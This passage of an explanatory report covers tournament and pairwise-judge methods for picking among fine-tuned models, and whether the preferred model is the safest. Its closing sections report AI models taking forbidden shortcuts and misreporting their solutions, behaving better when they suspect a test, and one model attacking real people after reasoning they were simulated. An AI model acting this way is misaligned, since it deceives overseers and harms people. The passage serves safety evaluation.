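The round robin agreed modestly better with human votes but required ten times as many comparisons. After the correction for length, it put four more of the 190 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena. The correction raised the correlations by 11 to 19 points, so the judge's preference for long responses distorted the ranking much more than the choice of format did.

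To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers designed a variant of the Swiss system called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model meets a randomly chosen model that already has a place in the ranking.
2. The procedure updates all the Bradley–Terry strengths.
3. The new model meets the opponent with the closest strength among those it hasn't met, and the procedure updates the strengths again.
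4. Step 3 repeats until the new model has played about log₂ s matches, where s is the number of models already ranked.

By our count, SWIM needs 65 of the 190 pairings for 20 models, and 15 of the 28 for eight models. Its rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round-robin rankings did. Xu and colleagues measured agreement over the whole ranking, so we don't know how often SWIM would put the right model first.

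### Cycle rates of other AI judges

Both judges are several generations old. Later studies have tested a wider range of models, many of which are also no longer current.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, so each document works like a pool of eight candidates. When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% (Llama-3.1-70B) and 4.1% (Mistral-Small-3.1) of the sets of three summaries were circular, an average of 0.5 to 2.3 circular sets per pool. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one. On the worst document, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced 17, more than the 14 expected from guessing.

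Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, checked sets of four responses for cycles. They found at least one cycle in 5.0% of the sets judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Each set of four contains four sets of three, so roughly 1% to 4% of the sets of three were cyclic, about the same as Gupta and Kumar found for older judges.

Long answers produced higher rates of circular preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates exclude sets in which the second of three answers won both of its comparisons. Such sets can't be circular, so excluding them raises the rates.

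| Source | What the rate measures | Observed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | circular sets of three | 0.2–2.9% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence | circular sets of three | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | sets of four with any cycle | 5.0–8.2% | 62.5% |
| Jahan and colleagues | circular sets of three, with some sets left out | 4.7–15.3% | 33% |

We calculated the last column assuming no ties. All these rates describe cycles on single prompts, so they don't measure how often a judge's overall win rates form a cycle.

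### Noise or stable preferences

Researchers disagree about what causes the cycles. Liu and colleagues treat them as mostly random error, which follows from their model of how judges make mistakes. If they are right, deleting the verdicts that cause cycles should improve a ranking. Gupta and Kumar tried a method that removes every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with counting wins, it agreed with human graders on the order of one more pair of systems for one judge and one fewer for another, and it made no difference for the other two. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise, but a stable cycle would also be hard to repair this way because no ranking fits it.

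*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents evidence that noise alone does not explain inconsistencies in language models' preferences. The researchers recorded models' choices, such as gpt-oss-20b's in moral dilemmas, and tested whether a single ranking plus independent noise could explain them. For every model and dataset, violations of strong transitivity were more frequent than such noise allows. Using several rankings at once predicted the choices better, similar to the example above, where three topics had different rankings. However, a violation of strong transitivity need not be a cycle, and these models were stating their own preferences, not judging other models' responses.

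Pokharel and colleagues found another departure from the simple model when they had three small models rank homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Under their Bradley–Terry model, the share of circular triads should fall quickly as the pool grows, but it stayed roughly constant in pools of up to 698 people. The judges' verdicts were therefore also inconsistent for people far apart in the ranking. Position bias may explain part of this, because the judges saw each pair in one random order, and a judge that chooses by position gives random verdicts even on easy pairs.

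The same experiment shows that a ranking can be stable and still contain many cycles. Qwen2.5-7B's rankings varied least between runs on all four datasets, but it also produced the most cycles on three of them. Getting the same winner from repeated tournaments therefore doesn't rule out a cycle.

### Seven sets of human votes

Human votes also form cycles. Gharat and colleagues checked which of the usual assumptions held in each of seven datasets of human preferences between models that generate text, images or video, answer questions about pictures, or search the web.

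| Assumption | Sets that satisfy it, of 7 |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 7 |
| Weak transitivity (no cycles) | 3 |
| Medium transitivity | 1 |
| Strong transitivity | 0 |

In the set of votes on questions about pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three, so the cycle didn't affect first place. The cycles in the other three sets didn't affect first place either. Among older chatbots, for example, three weak models formed a cycle, while GPT-4 beat every other model.

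The proof for KNOCKOUT assumes strong transitivity, which held in none of the seven sets, and the triangle inequality, which failed in all three sets where it could apply. Some of these failures are small. In one set of votes on generated images, model A beat D in 63% of votes and D beat C in 52%. Under strong transitivity, A should have beaten C in at least 63%, but it won 60%. Recorded vote shares contain sampling error, so a few small failures are almost inevitable when checking dozens of groups of three models.

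Chance is a poor explanation for the seven Condorcet winners, however. If every match were a coin toss, a pool of eight models would have a Condorcet winner only about 6% of the time, and a pool of five about 31% of the time.

A developer still can't count on finding a Condorcet winner. The same image votes cover eight models, which Gharat and colleagues call A to H. A beat every other model in at least 60% of votes. Among the others, B beat D in 52% of votes, D beat C in 52% and C beat B in 51%. Without A, the other seven models have no Condorcet winner. There was a winner because A stood out, and eight fine-tuned versions of the same model may well have no such leader.

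### Rejecting each candidate through one opponent

Gharat and colleagues also work out the least that any procedure must spend to find a Condorcet winner when models have different prices. As in Karnin's verification step, one clear defeat is enough to reject a candidate, and the cheapest opponent for this purpose need not be the winner. Their lower bound adds up these cheapest rejections:

expected cost ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) · Σₘ minₙ (cₘ + cₙ) / d(pₘₙ, ½).

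The sum covers every candidate m except the winner, and the minimum covers the opponents n that beat m. A response from candidate m costs cₘ, and m beats n with probability pₘₙ. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that probability and an even chance, which is close to 2Δ² when the margin Δ is small.

In their example, candidate 1 beats candidate 2 in 63% of judgements and candidate 3 in 65%, while candidate 2 beats candidate 3 in 60%. If all responses cost the same, comparing the other two with candidate 1 is the cheapest way to reject them. Once candidate 1's responses cost more than about 3.5 times as much as the others', comparing candidate 3 with candidate 2 is a cheaper way to reject it, even though this takes more judgements. If candidate 1's responses cost 19 times as much, we calculate that this lowers the total cost of rejecting both candidates by a third.

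Eight versions of one model cost about the same to run, so the rule simplifies to rejecting each version by comparing it with the opponent that beats it by the widest margin, as Karnin does. In the set of image votes, that opponent is always A. For δ = 0.05 and equal prices, the bound is about 280 judgements.

After each judgement, the algorithm of Gharat and colleagues estimates every win probability and uses this formula to calculate the ideal division of judgements among the pairs. It then compares the pair that is furthest below its ideal share. Like the algorithm of Goldberger and Rudi, it judges every pair at least a few times, and it stops when the data fit the hypothesis that the current leader is the winner much better than the hypothesis that any other model is.

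The researchers tested it on four of the seven sets by simulating judgements from the recorded win rates. The table shows the average total cost.

| Procedure | Images | Text | Questions about pictures | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their algorithm | 2,823 | 21.5 | 77.0 | 1,015 |
| The same, ignoring prices | 2,931 | 22.8 | 78.9 | 1,079 |
| Karnin's method, adapted to prices | 13,017 | over 10 times as much | 304 | 9,184 |
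| Round robin with equal spending on every pair | over 10 times as much | 73.8 | 364 | over 10 times as much |
| Their algorithm with a simpler stopping rule | 1,461 | 12.8 | 42.6 | 973 |

Taking prices into account saved only 2% to 6%. Most of the saving came from concentrating on informative pairs, since spending equally on every pair cost from three to more than ten times as much. The version with the simpler stopping rule was cheapest in all four sets, although the researchers prove that the first version's cost is the lowest possible as δ approaches zero. They set δ to 10⁻¹⁰, so these ratios may not hold for a developer who accepts a 5% risk.

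### What a cycle does to each format

A cycle below the top model does little harm to a knockout. Here, the cycle among B, C and D affects only which of them A meets. We estimated how often each format would pick A from the eight image models if each used 280 independent judgements in total. A knockout with 40 votes per match picks A about 87% of the time, and a round robin with 10 votes per match does so about 81% of the time.

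When the cycle includes the three best candidates, the draw decides which model wins the knockout, as in the four-candidate example. How much this matters depends on the margins. Without A, the image pool has a cycle at the top, but none of B, C and D loses to another model by more than two points, so a developer could accept any of them. In the cycle made by three topics, whichever model wins the knockout would lose 67% of judgements to a model it was never compared with.

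Testing the winner against all the others, as Haddenhorst and colleagues suggest, would reveal such a rival. The developer could then check which kinds of prompts cause the cycle.

In a round robin, a tie for the most wins often means only that the matches had too few votes, because chance cycles are most likely among closely matched finalists. Extra votes are then most useful in the matches between those finalists. The Swiss system and SWIM make the strongest candidates likely to meet, but neither guarantees that every finalist plays every other.

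## Whether the winning candidate is the safest one

A good procedure finds the candidate that judges favour, but that candidate may not be the safest.

### What clinicians preferred and what they rated as harmful

*Preferred, Not Safer* tests fairly directly whether the medical answers clinicians prefer come from the safest model. At least 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 language models. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness, among other criteria, and a rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure. The paper lists figures for 12 of the models. The table shows the four that clinicians preferred most and the two they preferred least.

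| Model | Preference rank | Bradley–Terry strength | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11 | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.70 | 15.7% |

These strengths imply that GPT-OSS-120B would win about 60% of comparisons with DeepSeek-Chat, although its failure rate is more than three times as high. At that margin of 0.10, a match of 150 votes would almost always pick the model with more failures.

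The paper reports correlations of −0.61 and −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but its table doesn't support them. From the 12 models listed, we calculate about −0.06 for both, and no figures for the missing model could bring the rank correlation close to −0.64. In this table, preference is almost uncorrelated with how often a model's answers are harmful.

The comparison between models has two weaknesses. The clinicians judged which answer was better, not which was safer. The models also answered different cases, so a model that received more of the hard ones would look more harmful than it is. Clinicians found a failure of harmlessness or accuracy in 89.9% of answers about heart traces but only 0.5% of answers in endocrinology.

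Ratings of two answers to the same case avoid the second problem. In 5,162 comparisons, the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both for harmlessness. The preferred answer was less safe in 4.0% of them and no safer in 46.0%, mostly because the two ratings were equal. When the ratings differed, the preferred answer was the safer one about 93% of the time. Clinicians may have given their preferred answer higher marks for everything, so the true agreement could be lower.

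The equal ratings matter because clinicians decide those votes on something other than harmlessness. Suppose A gives the safer answer in 31% of cases and B in 27%, and clinicians pick the safer answer 93% of the time when there is one. In the other 42% of cases, the answers are equally safe, and clinicians pick B's more polished answer 60% of the time. B then wins 52.5% of all votes, although A is safer.

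Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the first group scored 0.588, the second 0.551 and all the features together 0.731. Because the groups overlap so much, we don't conclude that presentation outweighs safety. Completeness can also be part of safety, since an answer that omits a warning sign may harm a patient.

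To correct for this, the researchers reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry strengths. Several of the more cautious models moved up. But at most about 6% of votes in the sample above qualify for reversal, and votes between equally rated answers are unchanged. The new ranking also relies on the same uneven mix of cases, and the researchers don't present it as a definitive safety ranking.

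Asking about safety directly would help. Chen and colleagues did so for the eight fine-tuned versions described at the start, but their question also required the response to be "appropriately helpful", so a judge could still trade safety against helpfulness. We would ask two questions about each pair, which response is safer and which is more helpful, and keep the results separate.

### Failures too rare to compare

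The clinicians saw failures often, but by the end of a safety selection the remaining candidates may fail on only one prompt in several hundred, which makes pairwise comparison very inefficient.

Suppose A fails on 0.1% of prompts and B on 0.3%, independently of each other. The judge is right whenever exactly one response fails, but on the other 99.6% of prompts the two responses are equally safe. If the judge must still choose one, it picks at random, and A wins 50.1% of judgements. The margin over 50% is 0.001, so by the formula from the first section, the match takes about 1.5 million judgements.

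If the judge can answer "no difference" and we discard those verdicts, only 0.4% of prompts produce a winner, but A wins three quarters of them. That margin of 0.25 over an even split requires 24 verdicts that name a winner, or about 6,000 prompts.

This saving depends on how often the judge actually uses the option. The number of prompts needed is roughly

s · ln(1/δ) / (2g²),

where s is the share of prompts on which the judge picks a side, and g is half the difference between the failure rates, here 0.001.

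| How often the judge answers "no difference" when neither response fails | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,500,000 |
| 5% of the time | 1,400,000 |
| 90% of the time | 155,000 |
| 98% of the time | 36,000 |
| Always | 6,000 |

The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested come close to the second row when they compare equally good responses directly, and to the third when they score each response separately. A tie option can also make verdicts less consistent, since it increased the number of cycles in the experiment by Xu, Ruis and colleagues. Before relying on a tie option, the developer should show the judge pairs of harmless responses in both display orders and count how often it still picks a winner.

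Unnecessary verdicts must also split evenly between the candidates. If the judge must always pick a side, B wins a long match when the judge favours it on slightly more than 50.1% of the harmless pairs, so a slight preference for B's style would be enough. If the judge picks a side on only 2% of harmless pairs, it can favour B in almost 55% of those before B wins.

In the best case, with 6,000 prompts, A fails about 6 times and B about 18. The developer could get the same counts by having the judge check each response by itself. For eight candidates this takes 48,000 checks, and the counts can be used to compare every pair. At 6,000 prompts per match, a knockout takes 42,000 comparisons and a round robin takes 168,000, with the judge reading two responses in each comparison. These totals exclude the extra votes needed to keep the risk of error low over several matches.

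If a judge can recognise a failure without seeing a second response, we would count failures instead of running either kind of tournament. Comparison is still useful for faults that are easier to see by contrast, such as leaving out a warning that the other response includes.

### Prompts chosen to provoke failures

The developer can also make failures more common by choosing harder prompts. If a set of prompts raises A's failure rate to 5% and B's to 15%, the comparison takes about 600 prompts with forced choices and about 110 with a judge that reliably answers "no difference".

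A test that uses prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour can rank the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose A fails on 15% of attempts to trick it into misbehaving and B on 5%, while on ordinary prompts A fails 0.1% of the time and B 0.3%. The test would rank B as safer, but B fails less often overall only if such attempts make up more than about 2% of real use.

The developer therefore needs an estimate of how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use. They can then test each kind separately, multiply its failure rate by its share of real use, and add up the results. This lets them test rare kinds with many prompts without distorting the total. A kind of failure that is far more serious than the others should also get a larger weight.

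### Safety as several criteria

Choosing those weights can be contentious, so a developer might instead rank the candidates on each criterion and favor whichever of two candidates ranks higher on most criteria. These comparisons can form a cycle, as the rankings on three topics did in an earlier example. On a formal logic exam in *Beyond Arrow*, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

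Averaging each model's ranks over the criteria avoids cycles, but adding a candidate to the pool can change the result, as it can change the Borda winner. On a history exam, the researchers added Llama-2 to a pool of 15 models that were all more accurate than it. Claude 3 Opus then fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the exam's 57 subjects.

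A majority vote among criteria works properly if the candidates can be placed on a single line, for example from most to least cautious, so that each criterion has one favoured point and ranks candidates lower the further they lie from it on either side. This condition, called single-peakedness, held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics examined. Versions of one model that differ mainly in how readily they refuse might satisfy it, and a developer can check whether they do from the rankings.

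Another option is to put off choosing the weights. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, look for all the undominated models, where a model is dominated if another is better on every criterion. Their method is a form of staged elimination:

1. Compare each remaining candidate with randomly chosen opponents, separately on each criterion, and estimate its average win rates.
2. Find the candidate whose status is clearest, and mark it as dominated or undominated if the evidence is strong enough.
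3. Stop collecting judgements about that candidate, but keep it as a possible opponent for the others.
4. Repeat with the remaining candidates, adding comparisons when no status is clear.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, average win rates rank the candidates in the same order as their strengths, so the method doesn't need to estimate the strengths. The number of comparisons it needs is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of criteria, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in the worst case.

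Shan and colleagues tested an elimination procedure on votes drawn from three collections of human preferences. It found the correct set of models in every run, and the same procedure without elimination needed between 4 and 17 times as many comparisons. Elimination did not carry its usual risk to a strong candidate here, because the procedure removes a model only when the evidence about it is clear.

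The result is usually a shortlist. In the smallest collection, with eight models and nine criteria, five models were undominated. We calculate that with three unrelated criteria, about 4.5 of eight models would remain on average. A developer still has to weigh the criteria to choose among the remaining models, but can discard those that are worse on every criterion.

None of these trials used safety as a criterion. The researchers also left out ties and votes that both responses were bad. "Both bad" votes are especially valuable for choosing a safe model because, unlike simple preferences, they give some information about how safe the responses are in absolute terms.

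### Testing the winner against a fixed limit

The lowest harmlessness failure rate in the clinicians' table was 5.0%, so even a procedure that always picked the safest model would have chosen one that gave a harmful answer about one time in twenty. The developer therefore needs to set a maximum failure rate before selecting a model and test the winner against it.

If a candidate fails on a share p of prompts, the probability that it passes all m independent prompts is (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.1%, this falls to 5% at about 3,000 prompts. A run of 3,000 prompts without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 prompts.

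A candidate is likely to pass only if its failure rate is well below the limit. One that fails on 0.05% of prompts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 prompts without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The developer can't repeat the test until a candidate passes, because each new attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

Running this test on every candidate can require more prompts than the developer can run. The developer can use a tournament to choose which candidate to test first, and the tournament doesn't need to be very reliable for that. If the first choice exceeds the limit, the developer can test the runner-up, but each further candidate adds to the risk that an unsafe one passes. Keeping the total risk to 5% across three candidates means allowing about 1.7% for each, which raises the number of prompts per candidate from 3,000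 to about 4,100.

### Why the winner looks safer than it is

The absolute test must use new prompts, because the results that made a candidate win exaggerate how good it is. Suppose eight versions all fail on exactly 2% of prompts, and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. The measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. The lowest of the eight would average about 1.4%, almost a third below the true rate, but the chosen version would average 2% on another 1,000 prompts. With 32 versions, the lowest measured rate would average about 1.1%.

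The winner's win rate is exaggerated in the same way. If eight equally safe candidates play a round robin with 10 votes per match, the one in first place wins about 59% of its votes on average. A developer who saw only this result might think there was a clear leader.

New prompts correct for luck but not for a judge's preference for a candidate's style. Suppose true safety and the judge's error for each candidate are both normally distributed and vary equally across the pool. Even with unlimited votes, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate would then be error. The developer would get about 71% of the safety gain from picking the truly safest of eight candidates instead of a random one. If the errors varied twice as much as true safety, this would fall to about 45%.

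A larger pool can also increase the risk of choosing a candidate that only looks safe. For example, suppose each version has a 2% chance of having learned to behave well only in tests, and that any such version always wins. The developer would release such a version 15% of the time with eight candidates and 48% of the time with 32. The final test needs a method that doesn't share the first judge's weaknesses, such as having an expert read the full record of what the model did, or using a program to check the outcome.

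A test of coding agents shows how a judge can miss such a failure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. Based on the model's explanations, some of the cases marked as cheating looked like grader mistakes. A closer reading showed that the model had described its solutions with different numbers from those in its code. A judge that compared only the explanations could not have detected this mismatch.

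### Candidates that behave differently in tests

In the same post, which peralice calls very tentative, adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave changed the result. On one task, this addition had the following effect on how often two versions of the model took the shortcut.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
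| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is ahead in both columns, but its lead grows from 23 points to 46. A third candidate that took the shortcut 20% of the time in both cases would be the safest of the three without the sentence and the second-safest with it. Even a judge that assessed every run perfectly would therefore pick a different winner in each case.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, did so in 96% of runs in one such test. This figure doesn't measure how often the thought affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and linked awareness of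 a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% of those for three other Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose.

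A change in behaviour during testing has little effect on the ranking if it is the same for all candidates. The ranking becomes unreliable when some candidates identify the purpose of a test more often than others, or change their behaviour more when they do. Eight fine-tuned versions of one model probably recognise tests about equally well, but a version trained on many examples that resemble safety tests might be an exception.

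A developer can look for this by running the finalists under several conditions, for instance telling them nothing about the test, its true purpose, or a false purpose. The developer then checks whether the gap between two candidates changes across conditions. With shortcut rates like those in the table, about 120 runs of each model in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. This check can miss a candidate that recognises the test in every condition, so it helps to include prompts from real use too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment and monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

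Another possible check is to read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may become less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Judges also need a rule for harmful behaviour by a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, the Anthropic model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly,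 it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model reasoned about simulation. In a pairwise comparison, the judge should therefore count such an attack against the candidate even if the candidate reasoned that its victims were simulated.
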